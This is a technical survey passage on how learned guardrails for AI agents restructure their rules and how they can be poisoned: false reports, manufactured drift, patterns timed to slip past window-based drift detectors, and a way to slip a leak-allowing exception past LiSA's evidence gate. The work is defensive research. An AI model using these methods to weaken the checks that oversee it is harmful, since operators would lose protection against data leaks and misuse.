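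Forgetting can help when the right verdicts have changed. If the company reversed its policy on confidential mail, PLASTIC would carry the outdated verdicts into the rearranged tree, while EFDT would forget them and start again. In the price-list example, however, all the forgotten verdicts were still right. Heyden and colleagues suggest that many real-world drifts leave the right verdicts wholly or partly unchanged, which would explain why PLASTIC did well without a drift detector.

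A tree could also save a deleted subtree in case its pattern returns. *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026) notes that decision trees are rarely designed to do this.

The 2026 work on Hoeffding adaptive splitting trees includes a version of EFDT called EFLAST, which adds splits triggered by a drift detector and still replaces whole branches, as EFDT does. Assis and colleagues tested it only in ensembles, where the versions based on the ordinary Hoeffding tree did better more often on real-world data. Revising splits is probably less valuable when 100 trees vote than in a single rulebase, where a bad revision also does more damage.

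### Keeping every split near the best

EFDT's guarantee assumes that examples come from an unchanging distribution. The FuDyADT algorithm, introduced in *Fully-Dynamic Decision Trees* (Bressan, Damay and Sozio, 2022), avoids that assumption. It works for any sequence of added and deleted examples, even one an adversary chooses. After every update, each split in its tree has a Gini gain within a fixed tolerance β of the best available on the stored examples.

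Changing a fraction x of the cases changes the Gini gain of any split by at most 12x, so a few updates to a large table have little effect. The method relies on this bound. Each node records its size at its last rebuild and the number of updates since. When the updates exceed a set fraction of that size, the algorithm rebuilds the subtree, or a somewhat larger one that contains it, from the stored cases. It doesn't require the exact best split, because a single case could then reverse the order of two nearly tied fields and force a rebuild of the whole tree.

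This guarantee requires a rebuild fraction below β/12.5. With β = 0.1, a node that held 1,000 cases needs a rebuild after about eight updates, so a company with five labelled cases a day would rebuild its entire tree roughly every two days. The average computing time per update stays low, growing only with a power of the logarithm of the number of cases. *Fully-Dynamic Approximate Decision Trees With Worst-Case Update Time Guarantees* (Bressan and Sozio, 2023) also limits the time each update can take. Neither result limits how many rules or verdicts change at once.

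A FuDyADT rebuild is less dangerous than an EFDT revision because the algorithm has all the old cases. It could put the confidentiality test at the root and restore the other two tests immediately. Deletion also helps after poisoning. If the company discovers that a dozen reports about the consultancy were false, it can remove them, and every split will again be close to the best for the remaining cases. The drawback is that any algorithm with a similar guarantee needs space roughly proportional to the number of cases times the number of fields, as Bressan and colleagues proved.

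A near-best split can still lead to the wrong verdict. FuDyADT stops splitting when a group is nearly pure, and the threshold depends on another tolerance, α. Suppose α = 0.1 and only 12 of 600 confidential emails to outsiders go to the auditors. The group's Gini index is then 0.039, below the stopping threshold of 0.05, so a rebuild would produce a single leaf that refuses all 600. The tree would lose its exception for the auditors even though the guarantee still holds. The guarantee also assumes that the stored labels are correct, so false reports count in full until someone deletes them.

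FuDyADT had a higher F1 score than EFDT on every dataset when given about the same running time, for example 86.1% against 79.7% on a dataset of poker hands. But Bressan and colleagues used rebuild fractions between 0.15 and 1.03 and set both tolerances to zero, which breaks the theorem's conditions, so they did not test the version with the guarantee. Their results also list the same pair of F1 scores for the very different electricity-price and forest-cover datasets, so at least one pair is probably a copying error.

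### How often clusters have to change

SafeHarbor organises its rules by cluster, and researchers in consistent clustering study how often clusters must change as cases arrive. A typical algorithm chooses k centres and assigns each case to the nearest one. It must keep the total or largest distance within a constant multiple of the best possible.

*Consistent k-Clustering* (Lattanzi and Vassilvitskii, 2017) proved that when cases are added and never removed, some sequences of n cases require on the order of k log n changes to maintain k clusters. Its algorithm needs at most on the order of k² log⁴ n changes. For ten clusters and a million cases, that expression exceeds three million even with natural logarithms, which is more than one change per case, so the bound is of little use at that size. In the paper's experiments, the number of changes grew only about as fast as log n. A later result,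 restated in *Online Differentially Private Consistent Clustering* (2026), reduces the bound to k times a power of log n.

Deletions remove this protection. *Fully Dynamic Consistent k-Center Clustering* (2023) explains that repeatedly adding and removing one important point can force a change every time. Buchbinder, Levin and Yang (2025), in *Competitively Consistent Clustering*, consider such sequences unrealistic. Their algorithm uses slightly more centres and keeps the number of changes within logarithmic factors of the minimum achievable by someone who knew the whole sequence in advance. If the data force constant changes, however, that minimum is high, so the guarantee permits constant restructuring.

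Counting changed centres also doesn't show how many cases each change affects. *Clustering with Label Consistency* (Chakraborty, Fichtenberger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cluster that contains some bad actors, where moving one centre can put all the original points into the cluster treated as malicious. The paper instead limits how many old points may switch clusters. For the version of the problem that minimises the largest distance between a point and its centre, its algorithm keeps to that limit and produces a largest distance at most six times the smallest achievable under it.

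This limit is closer to what a guardrail needs. In the company's tree, one revision changed 350 verdicts, and a limit of 20 would have blocked it. But the theorem is about the distance between points, not whether a verdict is right, so the same limit would block a legitimate policy change that affected 350 cases.

### When the rules are text

A language model that rewrites a rule can lose an exception in much the same way. Suppose a SafeHarbor leaf bans sending confidential files outside the company but allows financial records to go to the audit firm. Someone posing as an auditor then asks for the payroll, and SafeHarbor merges this attack into the leaf. The model might rewrite the rule as "Do not send financial records outside the company, even if the request mentions an audit. Documents the company has already published are exempt." The new rule stops the attack but also blocks sending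 records to the real auditors.

The loss is harder to notice in a rewritten paragraph than in a decision tree. Software can list the leaves that EFDT deleted, but the new paragraph may look more complete than the original. The loss may also be harder to reverse. EFDT can relearn the auditors' exception from labelled traffic, whereas SafeHarbor keeps no counts and rewrites a leaf only when another attack is close to that leaf.

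SafeHarbor's instruction to combine the old and new exemptions should help, but small risks add up over many unchecked rewrites. If each rewrite had a 98% chance of preserving the auditors' exemption, its chance of surviving 50 rewrites would be 36%.

PLASTIC suggests a safer design that separates the arrangement of the rules from the learned verdicts. A guardrail could store each exception as its own record, with support and contradiction counts. The model could reword or move the general ban, but removing an exception would require a separate, explicit edit. For rules with structured conditions like VEPA's, software could also check that a rearrangement left every verdict unchanged.

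No such proof is possible for rules written in free text, so the guardrail would have to run the old and new wordings on stored cases and look for regressions, as VEPA does before accepting an edit. This check protects only the exceptions that the stored cases cover. A random sample of past traffic could easily contain no emails to the auditors, so the guardrail should keep at least one test case for every exception.

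## Learners under attack: displaced centroids and false drift

In the price-list example, EFDT lost the auditors' exception even though every label was correct and nobody intended harm. Someone who understood the tree could deliberately poison it to cause the same loss, without any false reports, by having the agent send many genuine price lists.

Poisoning can serve several aims. In an integrity attack, the attacker tries to make the guardrail miss harm, as with the false complaints about the consultancy. In an availability attack, the attacker tries to make it refuse legitimate work, for example by reporting the auditors' mail as leaks until the guardrail blocks it. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) describes an extreme version in which junk data causes so many false alarms that the operator turns the system off. An attacker may also try to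 cause needless restructuring, so that the guardrail discards good evidence and people have to review the new rules.

### How far an attacker can move an average

Kloft and Laskov studied a simple learner that was common in network security. It represents each past example as a vector and accepts a new example if it lies within a fixed radius of their average, the centroid. Only accepted examples update the centroid. An attacker whose example lies outside the radius can first send acceptable examples that pull the centroid towards it. Kloft and Laskov assume the attacker knows the algorithm and its current state, and can add examples but not change stored ones.

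If the centroid c is the average of n examples, adding x gives

c′ = (nc + x)/(n + 1) = c + (x − c)/(n + 1)

The learner accepts a new example x only if it is within distance r of the centroid c. If c is the mean of n examples, adding x moves it by at most r/(n + 1). The attacker moves the centroid furthest toward the target by placing x at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the target.

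Let D be the total distance moved towards the target, divided by r. In a memory that keeps everything, each step is smaller than the last, and after i attack examples

D ≤ 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

The number of examples the attacker needs therefore grows exponentially with the distance. But the same shrinking steps prevent the learner from following legitimate changes. If the memory has a fixed size n and drops old examples as new ones arrive, the steps stay at r/n and D = i/n, so the number of examples the attacker needs grows only in proportion to the distance.

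Both results assume that the attacker supplies every new example. If the attacker supplies only a share ν, honest examples pull the centroid back. Each attack example moves it forward by r/n, and each honest one moves it back by Dr/n on average. These effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the average displacement never exceeds

D = ν/(1 − ν)

The table applies these results to a memory of 1,000 examples. The middle columns show how many attack examples the attacker needs if they supply all the new data.

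| Target's distance outside the boundary | Memory keeps everything | Memory forgets | Minimum share of new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 radii | 106 | 100 | 9% |
| 0.5 radii | 649 | 500 | 33% |
| 1 radius | 1,719 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 | 75% |

For nearby targets, a memory that keeps everything offers almost no extra protection, and limiting the attacker's share of the new data is much more effective. An attacker who supplies 10% of that data can move the centroid by only 0.11 radii on average, however long the attack lasts. A shift of 0.1 radii takes about 2,560 new examples, 256 of them the attacker's. The same calculation gives the same limit for a memory that keeps everything, but a shift of 0.1 radii then takes about 11,900 examples.

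Kloft and Laskov tested their bounds on web requests recorded over ten days at a German research institute, with 20 real exploits as targets. When the attacker supplied all the new data, replacing between 2% and 35% of a 250-example memory was enough for the attack to succeed. The exploits lay 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary, so their formula gave the share of traffic an attacker would need to control as between 5.5% and 15.2%. For the most distant exploit, a simulated attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

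In that attack, the memory replaced an average of its old evidence at each step. Replacing the stored example most similar to the new one keeps the memory varied, but in simulations the centroid still moved at a steady rate, and it moved faster when the vectors had more dimensions. With 100 dimensions, this memory was less secure than the one that replaced an average. Text embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions, so a guardrail would gain little from this approach.

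The limit on displacement also assumes that the learner keeps accepting honest examples. As the centroid moves, some of them fall outside the radius and stop pulling it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard that restores a safe earlier state if the share of honest examples refused exceeds α. The limit then becomes

D ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

For an attacker with 10% of the traffic, the limit is 0.117 radii if α is 0.5% and 0.170 if α is 5%. A strict threshold keeps it close to the original 0.111.

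### Guardrails that search by centroid

SafeHarbor also uses centroids, and the formula for a single step applies to any average, so new clusters are the easiest to move. SafeHarbor adds an attack to an existing cluster if their similarity is at least 0.5, an angle of up to 60°. A new attack at 60° turns the centroid of a one-member cluster by 30°, but turns the centroid of a cluster with 100 closely grouped members by only about half a degree.

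The limit on an attacker's share also applies here, but the share has to be measured within each cluster. Suppose a guardrail stores 100 new examples a week, only one of which belongs to a cluster about payroll fraud. An attacker who adds one example a week to that cluster contributes about 1% of all new data but half of the cluster's new data, and could eventually move its centroid by a full radius. A limit on each user's share of total traffic would not prevent this.

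A displaced centroid does less direct damage in SafeHarbor than in an anomaly detector. In Kloft and Laskov's system, moving the centroid far enough makes the learner accept the attack. In SafeHarbor, it only changes which rules the search retrieves, and a language model still judges the request. SafeHarbor also takes rules from several clusters, so it may still retrieve the right one. But if a request is almost equally close to two centroids, a tiny shift could swap their order in the ranking, so there is no fixed distance that a centroid can safely move.

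The bounds do not cover the text of the rules. Averaging limits the effect of each example to r/(n + 1), but there is no comparable limit on how much one example can change a rule when a language model rewrites it. One false example could lead the model to remove the auditors' exemption from a leaf that reflects 100 earlier attacks. Researchers studying AI agents' memories have likewise found that a small amount of planted content can change an agent's later behaviour.

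Drift also weakens the guarantee, because Kloft and Laskov assume that honest examples remain centred on the original centroid. If the company's own traffic moves in the direction the attacker wants, honest examples no longer pull the centroid back and may push it further that way. The learner then needs a way to distinguish real drift from changes the attacker has manufactured.

### False drift

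In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) distinguish two forms of poisoned drift, in which attackers imitate real drift. Instance-based poisoning consists of separate corrupted examples, such as cases with the wrong label. These are unlikely to cause a false alarm, but they can slow or exaggerate the learner's response to a real change. Concept-based poisoning consists of false examples that form a coherent pattern, such as a dozen complaints about the same consultancy. Because the pattern looks like a new policy, it can trigger a false alarm or cancel out the learner's response to a real change.

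In the usual arrangement, which Korycki and Krawczyk describe, the learner starts training a replacement on recent examples when the drift detector issues a warning, and switches to it when the detector signals drift. A false alarm therefore makes the learner replace a working model with one trained partly on the attacker's examples, which is a form of catastrophic restructuring. HAT keeps an old branch until a new one outperforms it, but this rule would help only if the comparison used cases the attacker had not supplied.

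Poisoned drift also wastes reviewers' labels. Many learners ask people to label the cases that look most unfamiliar, and attackers design their examples to look that way. Even if the reviewers recognise every one as false, they have less time for the auditors' mail.

### A detector that resists poisoning

Korycki and Krawczyk's own detector is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns a compressed description of recent examples and their labels. It works as follows:

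1. The network tries to reconstruct each new example and its label from the compressed description.
2. It averages the reconstruction error over small batches of 25 to 100 examples.
3. It measures whether that error is rising or falling over recent batches.
4. A statistical test checks whether the earlier trend helps predict the later one. If it does not, the detector signals drift.

The detector keeps learning, so an attacker could also poison its description of normal data. Korycki and Krawczyk added two protections. One limits how much examples with extreme errors can change the network. The other models noise and gives each input a gate that can switch the input off if it appears corrupted.

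This design assumes that poisoned examples are a small, intermittent part of the stream, whereas real drift becomes more common over time. That is plausible for a busy network, but less so for a guardrail that receives five reports a day, where an attacker could easily file more reports about one rule than everyone else combined.

Korycki and Krawczyk ran their experiments on 12 streams, six of them artificial, with one million to 9.6 million examples each. Each detector worked with the same adaptive Hoeffding tree. The instance-based attacks randomly changed 5% to 25% of the labels, and the concept-based attacks inserted 10 to 100 artificial patterns of 250 examples each.

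They measured the results with "relative loss of robustness". If M₀ is the accuracy on the clean stream and M_l the accuracy at poisoning level l, the loss is

RLR_l = (M₀ − M_l) / M₀

For example, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 72% is a loss of 0.2. Lower scores should therefore be better, but the paper treats the highest scores as the best. The published average also uses weights that add up to 1 and then divides by the number of levels, so with five levels it could never exceed 0.2, yet the reported scores go up to 0.95. The scores make more sense as the share of accuracy that remained, and they are safer to use for ranking than for measuring the damage. Anyone relying on the figures should consult *Correction* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2024), a two-page correction to the journal article.

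The table averages the reported scores over the 12 streams. EDDM, a variant of DDM that monitors the distance between errors, had the lowest average of the five standard detectors. WSTD, which compares older and newer results with a rank test, had the highest.

| Poisoning | Labels available | EDDM | WSTD | Robust detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random wrong labels | All | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
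| False patterns | All | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Random wrong labels | 5% to 30% | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| False patterns | 5% to 30% | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

The robust detector scored highest on every stream. Its advantage was largest against false patterns, which are also the greater danger to a guardrail. Averaged over full and sparse labels, the network scored 0.35 against false patterns with neither protection, 0.48 with only the limit on extreme examples, 0.60 with only the noise model, and 0.70 with both. Against random wrong labels, limiting extreme examples helped more than the noise model did.

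These results are promising, but they don't show that the detector can tell an attack from a real change. Korycki and Krawczyk measured the tree's accuracy and did not count false alarms. They also did not design their attacks to defeat the robust detector. Randomly changed labels are closer to noise than to a coordinated attack, even though Korycki and Krawczyk insist on distinguishing the two.

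The damage is also surprisingly large. The false patterns added at most 25,000 examples, about 2.5%, to a stream of a million or more. Yet Korycki and Krawczyk report that at high poisoning levels, the tree was less accurate than random guessing with every standard detector. Repeated false alarms could cause large losses in accuracy, but an effect this strong needs independent replication.

### Drift that a detector cannot see

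An attacker can also try to prevent an alarm. In *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) studied detectors that compare two windows of data and worked out which changes they can never detect. If both windows always contain the same mixture of data, the detector cannot detect the change, whatever statistical measure it uses.

For example, suppose a detector compares the last seven days of requests with the seven days before. If harmful requests arrive only on Fridays, in the same numbers each week, every window contains one Friday's requests. The distribution changes sharply every Thursday night, but the two windows always match. More generally, a detector that compares two adjacent sliding windows of length l misses any pattern that repeats with period l.

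A detector's reference window affects which changes it can miss. If the reference is a fixed period at the start, the detector misses later patterns whose repeat length equals that of the sliding window and whose average matches the reference. If the reference keeps growing, the detector misses only changes within the initial period. A detector that compares only whole, separate blocks of data can miss any change inside a block.

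Hinder and colleagues tested the theory on artificial streams of 1,000 examples, and the results matched its predictions in all but one case. They used sliding windows of 100 examples and ran each setting 500 times. When a repeating pattern was as long as two sliding windows, the smallest p-value in the stream was above 0.27 in about 90% of runs, so the test gave no sign of drift. A detector with a fixed reference window of 100 examples also missed this pattern, but detectors with a fixed window of 150 or a growing reference found it easily.

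Combining detectors with different windows is a simple remedy. In the Friday example, adding a detector with a five-day window would expose the pattern. A pattern could escape both detectors only if it repeated every five days and every seven, which means repeating every day. However, each extra detector can add false alarms.

The same blind spot can be useful. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network where demand changes at weekends. One-day windows caused alarms every weekend, while one-week windows were unaffected by the weekly cycle and mainly detected the leak. A company could likewise choose windows that filter out its normal working week, but an attacker who followed the same schedule would be harder to detect.

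ADWIN avoids this problem because it tries every cut in its window, but it monitors only one average. If a guardrail starts missing ten more harmful requests a week and wrongly refuses ten fewer legitimate ones, its total error stays the same. An ADWIN detector on total error would not detect either change, which is another reason to monitor the two kinds of error separately.

### Alarms are weak evidence of an attack

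*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) explains that ordinary drift detectors are poorly suited to identifying attacks because they treat all changes alike, while an attacker's changes depend on the model the defender has deployed. An alarm shows that something has changed, but not whether somebody was responding to the guardrail's own rules.

Later tests support this caution. *Online AutoML* (2026) poisoned learners that monitor networks of connected devices and used EDDM to watch their predictions. A few alarms coincided with poisoning, but most did not. EDDM was probably a poor choice for this purpose, because in Oda's experiments it gave false alarms on unchanging data at every setting tried.

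Oda could tune the error-based detectors to avoid such false alarms, but they still signalled a need to retrain when only the inputs had changed. An attacker could exploit this with a burst of unusual but genuine requests, all correctly labelled, which might be enough to make a guardrail rebuild rules that were still right.

Too many alarms also create an opening for other attacks. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30-day monitoring periods with five detectors that compare incoming data with a reference sample. The population stability index, a common measure, gave frequent false alarms on batches of fewer than about 200 examples. The paper warns that engineers who receive too many alerts start to ignore or switch them off. An attacker would then face less scrutiny without having to defeat the detector.

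Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) found in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* that attacks designed for malware classifiers work differently against the drift detectors used alongside them. The two components are built differently and serve different purposes, so a guardrail with a drift detector needs tests that attack the classifier and the detector together.

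### Defences and what they cost

Kloft and Laskov's main defence is to stop learning when false refusals rise. In their tests, the initial rate was 0.1%, and a threshold of 0.5% was high enough to avoid interrupting normal operation. They suggest holding back new training data, for instance for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the rate. This works for a busy web server. At a rate of 0.5%, a company with five labelled legitimate cases a day would expect one false refusal every 40 days, so it could not tell quickly whether the rate had crossed the threshold.

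Freezing the rulebase also blocks useful learning. When the auditors arrive, false refusals rise because the rule is out of date, and a freeze would keep it that way. An attacker could cause enough false refusals to trigger a freeze, then use a new kind of attack that the guardrail could no longer learn to stop. A person would have to review each freeze, which takes time but is safer than relying on the error rate alone.

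Another approach is to remove suspicious examples before learning from them. Kloft and Laskov describe earlier work that trained many small models on different parts of the data and rejected examples that some of them classified as abnormal. This removed small amounts of accidental contamination, but an attacker who knows the small models can create examples that all of them classify as normal.

Adversarial training, which adds attack examples to the training data, is not a reliable solution either. *Online AutoML* found that it did not consistently protect against wrong labels. The best learner also depended on the attack. At the highest poisoning rate, one ensemble had the best F1 score against wrong labels (0.904) and another had the best against added noise (0.933).

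Rejection by negative impact tests the effect of an example instead of its appearance. This method, which researchers developed for spam filters, trains one version of the learner with the new example and one without it. It compares them on a trusted set of labelled cases and rejects the example if it makes the results worse. A guardrail could use this method on reports, but it has several weaknesses:

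- **Coverage:** The trusted set reveals only damage to the kinds of cases it contains, so a targeted attack is much harder to catch than one that damages many rules.
- **Delayed effects:** In the earlier Hoeffding example, the leaf split only after the ninth permission. If the method tests reports one at a time, the first eight false ones have no effect and pass. It would reject the ninth, but the other eight would stay in the counts, and the next honest report about the consultancy would be rejected too.
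- **Drift:** If the trusted set still contains 20 old refusals of mail to the audit firm, honest reports that lead to the new exception will appear to cause 20 errors. The guardrail would reject them until someone updated the labels.
- **Computing cost:** With 500 trusted cases and five reports a day, a guardrail that uses a language model as judge would need 2,500 extra judgements a day, even if it stored the old version's results.

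Testing related reports together would solve the problem of delayed effects. All nine reports about the consultancy would then be accepted or rejected as a group. The guardrail would need a way to recognise related reports, and it would have to wait until enough had arrived.

Limiting each source's influence can protect the centroid without a trusted set. If 20 people supply equal shares of the data, one attacker controls 5% and, by the centroid formula, can move the centroid by at most 0.053 radii on average, just too little for even the easiest exploit in Kloft and Laskov's tests. Three attackers working together would control 15% and could move it by up to 0.176 radii, enough for nearly all the exploits. Kloft and Laskov therefore consider a limit on traffic insufficient by itself.

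For a guardrail that counts reports, the simplest limit is one report per person per rule. Nine false complaints about the consultancy would then require nine accounts. The limit would also slow learning from legitimate reports, because one or two people in the finance department probably send most of the auditors' mail. Even if they reported every wrongful refusal, they would count as only two sources, so the exception might never reach the nine reports it needs. Letting the same person count again for a later, separate incident would help them, but it would also help a patient attacker.

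The protection also depends on how hard it is to get another account. In a company where every report comes from a verified employee, finding nine accomplices would be difficult. If anyone can register with an email address, one person can create nine accounts in a few minutes.

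## LiSA: letting a policy act only after enough reports support it

LiSA, which Kim and colleagues published in May 2026, writes a policy as soon as a reported mistake suggests one, but does not apply the policy until enough evidence supports it. It does not limit how many reports one person can file.

The base guardrail, a language model that LiSA never retrains, makes every decision. LiSA adds relevant parts of its memory to the model's prompt. If the memory has nothing suitable, the base guardrail decides alone. The agent is therefore still guarded after LiSA retires a bad policy, whereas deleting a refusal rule from a plain rule learner could leave the agent unguarded.

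### Broad policies and local rules

At the end of each day, a stronger model reads that day's reported mistakes and writes up to three broad policies, each in plain language with a recommended verdict. One policy from the experiments allows people in confidential roles to share general or public information, such as event schedules.

LiSA then rebuilds the whole set of policies. It embeds every stored statement, groups statements with similar embeddings, and merges each group by using the statement nearest its centre to represent the rest. That statement receives the group's combined support and contradiction counts. No model rewrites the text, so LiSA avoids the gradual broadening that threatens SafeHarbor's leaves. It also retains the original statements, so a later rebuild can undo a bad merge.

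A merge can still hide an exception. Suppose one statement bans sending financial records outside the company, and another bans it except when the recipient is the audit firm. If LiSA groups them and picks the first, it stops applying the exception and counts the reports that supported it as support for the stricter ban.

Local rules handle cases that look alike but need different verdicts. LiSA groups the reported cases and looks for groups with at least one "allow" and one "refuse". For each of these groups, it uses a fixed template to produce a rule for each verdict and list the features that differ. In an example from the paper, telling someone that a friend attended a public lecture was appropriate when the lecture was about interfaith dialogue, but not when a fringe group with radical beliefs was involved. These paired rules are LiSA's closest equivalent to a split, but the broad policy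 stays in place alongside them.

The memory contains only reported mistakes, so LiSA can't draw such a boundary until the guardrail has erred on both sides of it. When the auditors arrive, every report about their mail has the corrected verdict "allow". A group with only one verdict produces no local rule, so the auditors get a broad permission. If that permission is too broad and a file leaks to another firm, someone must report the leak before LiSA can add a local rule.

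### The evidence gate

A policy with one supporting report and no contradictions has a perfect record, but it could easily be wrong. LiSA's evidence gate therefore depends on the amount of evidence as well as the success rate.

Let θ be the probability that a broad policy gives the right verdict when LiSA uses it. Before any reports, LiSA treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s supporting and c contradicting reports, θ has a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution, with density proportional to θ^s (1 − θ)^c. The policy's confidence score is the 5% quantile of this distribution, the value that θ exceeds with 95% probability. Kim and colleagues let a broad policy into the prompt only if its score is at least 0.55.

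Without contradictions, the probability that θ is below x is x^(s+1). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

score = 0.05^(1/(s+1))

The score is 0.224 after one supporting report, 0.473 after three and 0.549 after four, just below the threshold. The fifth report raises it to 0.607, and the policy takes effect. A lower bound from Hoeffding's inequality would need eight clean reports at the same settings, because it assumes the greatest possible variance even when all the reports agree.

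Each early contradiction requires about two more supporting reports:

| Contradictions | Supporting reports needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 11 |
| 5 | 15 |

The gate is less strict than a single check at the 5% level, because LiSA checks it repeatedly. If LiSA checked after every report, a policy that was right only half the time would have about an 8% chance of passing at some point in its first 23 reports. Later contradictions would probably remove the policy, but it would influence decisions until then.

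An operator can set separate thresholds for permissions and refusals. Raising the permission threshold to 0.8 would require 13 clean reports instead of five, which could help if employees report bounced emails more often than leaks. Kim and colleagues offer this option but do not claim to have shown that it controls the balance between the two errors. In their simulations, most policies that passed the gate soon scored so high that changing the thresholds revealed little.

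### Where a narrower rule can help

Kim and colleagues justify local rules with a quantity they call conflict mass. Let z be a group of requests that one broad policy covers, Pr(z) its share of all traffic, and η(z) the share of the group that deserves refusal. Then

conflict mass = Pr(z) · min{η(z), 1 − η(z)}

If the guardrail gives the whole group a single verdict, the best choice is the majority verdict, which is wrong for everyone in the minority. A perfect split would correct all of those errors, so the conflict mass is the most that any split of the group can reduce the overall error rate.

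Suppose 20% of the company's requests are confidential emails to outsiders, and 30% of those now go to the auditors. The conflict mass is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so an exception can reduce total error by at most six percentage points. A group with 4% of the traffic has a conflict mass of at most 0.02, even if its verdicts are evenly divided, so it offers less room for improvement.

The formula does not show whether a useful split exists. If 10% of the labels in a group are random mistakes, its conflict mass comes out positive even though no feature separates the right labels from the wrong ones. The formula also weights a leak and a false refusal equally.

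LiSA does not use conflict mass to decide where to add rules. It records how mixed each group is, but it requires no minimum level of mixing and ignores the group's share of traffic. A group with 99 refusals and one permission therefore gets local rules, just as an evenly divided group does. The counts also give a poor estimate of the true η(z) because they come only from reported mistakes.

### What the propositions cover

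Two of the paper's propositions support these mechanisms. One proves the limit on what a split can achieve. The other shows that if a broad policy passes the gate with threshold τ and quantile δ, then, given the policy's counts, the probability that θ is below τ is at most δ and the expected error is at most (1 − τ) + δ.

With the default settings, that limit is 0.45 + 0.05, or 50%. The limit is loose, since a policy with five clean reports has an expected error of one in seven under the same model. The one-in-seven figure depends on the reports being independent, correctly labelled and similar to the cases the policy will face later.

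Kim and colleagues describe the results as "component-level design support rather than end-to-end guarantees". The propositions do not model how the language model responds to its prompt, which policies the search retrieves, or how current decisions affect later reports. The effect on later reports matters because a policy gains evidence from use only after it has passed the gate. Nguyen and colleagues warn that testing a rule on the reports that inspired it makes it look better than it is. They were discussing VEPA's similar gate, but the warning also applies to LiSA.

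### Results with clean and noisy reports

Kim and colleagues simulated deployment with AgentHarm and two privacy benchmarks, PrivacyLens+ and ConFaide+. The privacy benchmarks test judgments about whether sharing information is appropriate, and include ambiguous cases where a small change in context reverses the verdict. The privacy tests ran for ten simulated days with 50 requests a day, and the AgentHarm test ran for five days with 60 a day.

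At the end of each day, every method received the correct verdicts for only its own mistakes and updated its memory. The experimenters then tested each method on a fixed set of unseen cases, 500 for each privacy benchmark and 116 for AgentHarm. They kept variants of the same scenario together, so no scenario appeared in both the stream and the test set.

The strongest competitor was based on *ReasoningBank* (2025), a memory system that extracts general strategies from an agent's successes and failures. The guardrail experiment provided only failures, so Kim and colleagues reduced it to broad policies with no local rules and no gate. The comparison therefore shows what LiSA's additions contribute, but not how the full ReasoningBank would perform. Another competitor, Synapse, retrieves similar past cases without turning them into policies.

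The table gives the macro-F1 scores on the final day, averaged over the three benchmarks and five runs. For the noisy tests, the experimenters flipped each reported label with a fixed probability.

| Method | No flipped labels | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |
| ReasoningBank, adapted | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| Synapse | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| AGrail | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
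| Base guardrail alone | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |

LiSA had the highest score at every noise level. AGrail and Synapse lost less accuracy as noise increased, but they had gained less from clean reports. A wrong label in Synapse affects only similar cases, whereas a broad policy can spread the error widely.

With clean reports, most of LiSA's advantage came from its local rules. Removing them reduced the score from 0.962 to 0.931, while removing the gate reduced it only to 0.959. The gate mainly made the results more consistent, reducing the standard deviation between runs from 0.025 to 0.013.

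The gate mattered much more with noisy reports. With 20% of labels flipped, LiSA scored 0.854 without a gate, about the same as the adapted ReasoningBank. A gate based on plain accuracy, s/(s + c), raised the score to 0.883, and the Beta quantile raised it to 0.917. The difference between the two gates is about twice its standard error, so the five runs are reasonable but not conclusive evidence that the Beta version is better. Kim and colleagues did not test a simple minimum count, such as five reports with a clear majority, which might have given much of the same benefit.

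The quality of the policies also depends on the model that writes them. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the much smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reduced the clean score from 0.962 to 0.915, a larger drop than removing the local rules caused.

These tests did not include drift, since the correct verdicts never changed. The noise was also unlike poisoning, because every reported case was a real mistake, and flipping its corrected label only restored the guardrail's original verdict. In a real system, a simple check could reject a report whose "correction" matches the original decision. An attacker would instead complain about a correct refusal, as in the consultancy example, and the experiment included no such reports. The earlier poisoning test of Membrane came closer, because Choi and colleagues chose false feedback to push decisions in a particular direction.

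Nguyen and colleagues, four of whom also worked on LiSA, later tested it under different conditions. They revealed labels for a random half of all cases, including those the guardrail had decided correctly, so a flipped label could make a correct decision look wrong. On a mixture of three other benchmarks, LiSA scored 0.80 with clean labels and AGrail 0.78. With 10% of labels flipped at random, LiSA scored 0.76 and AGrail 0.77, so LiSA's advantage under noise disappeared. When the false labels all concerned prompt-injection attacks, LiSA scored 0.78.

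The same study found that LiSA's updates caused regressions on 8.5% of the cases that every method had originally decided correctly, compared with 7.5% for AGrail and 6.6% for a Hoeffding tree. LiSA does not test a rebuilt memory on old cases before using it, so the gate cannot prevent a well-supported policy from overturning correct decisions.

### Ways past the gate

The gate applies only to broad policies. Kim and colleagues exempt local rules because these exist to expose disagreements, and waiting for strong evidence would hide the boundary. The exemption also gives a single false report considerable influence.

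Suppose someone once reported that a confidential file had been leaked to an outside firm. An attacker then complains that the guardrail wrongly refused a similar email to the consultancy. If LiSA groups the two cases, their opposite verdicts cause the next rebuild to produce a local rule that allows mail like the attacker's. The template describes this rule as a narrow exception, and the guardrail's prompt lets a narrow exception override a broader rule. The only remaining protection is then the model's judgement. It may still refuse, because the prompt can also include the opposite rule and shows how little evidence supports each one.

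Alongside the policies, LiSA also puts up to five individual reports in the model's prompt, each a similar past case with its reported verdict. These reports do not pass through the gate either, and they appear only when the search has also found a local rule or an approved broad policy.

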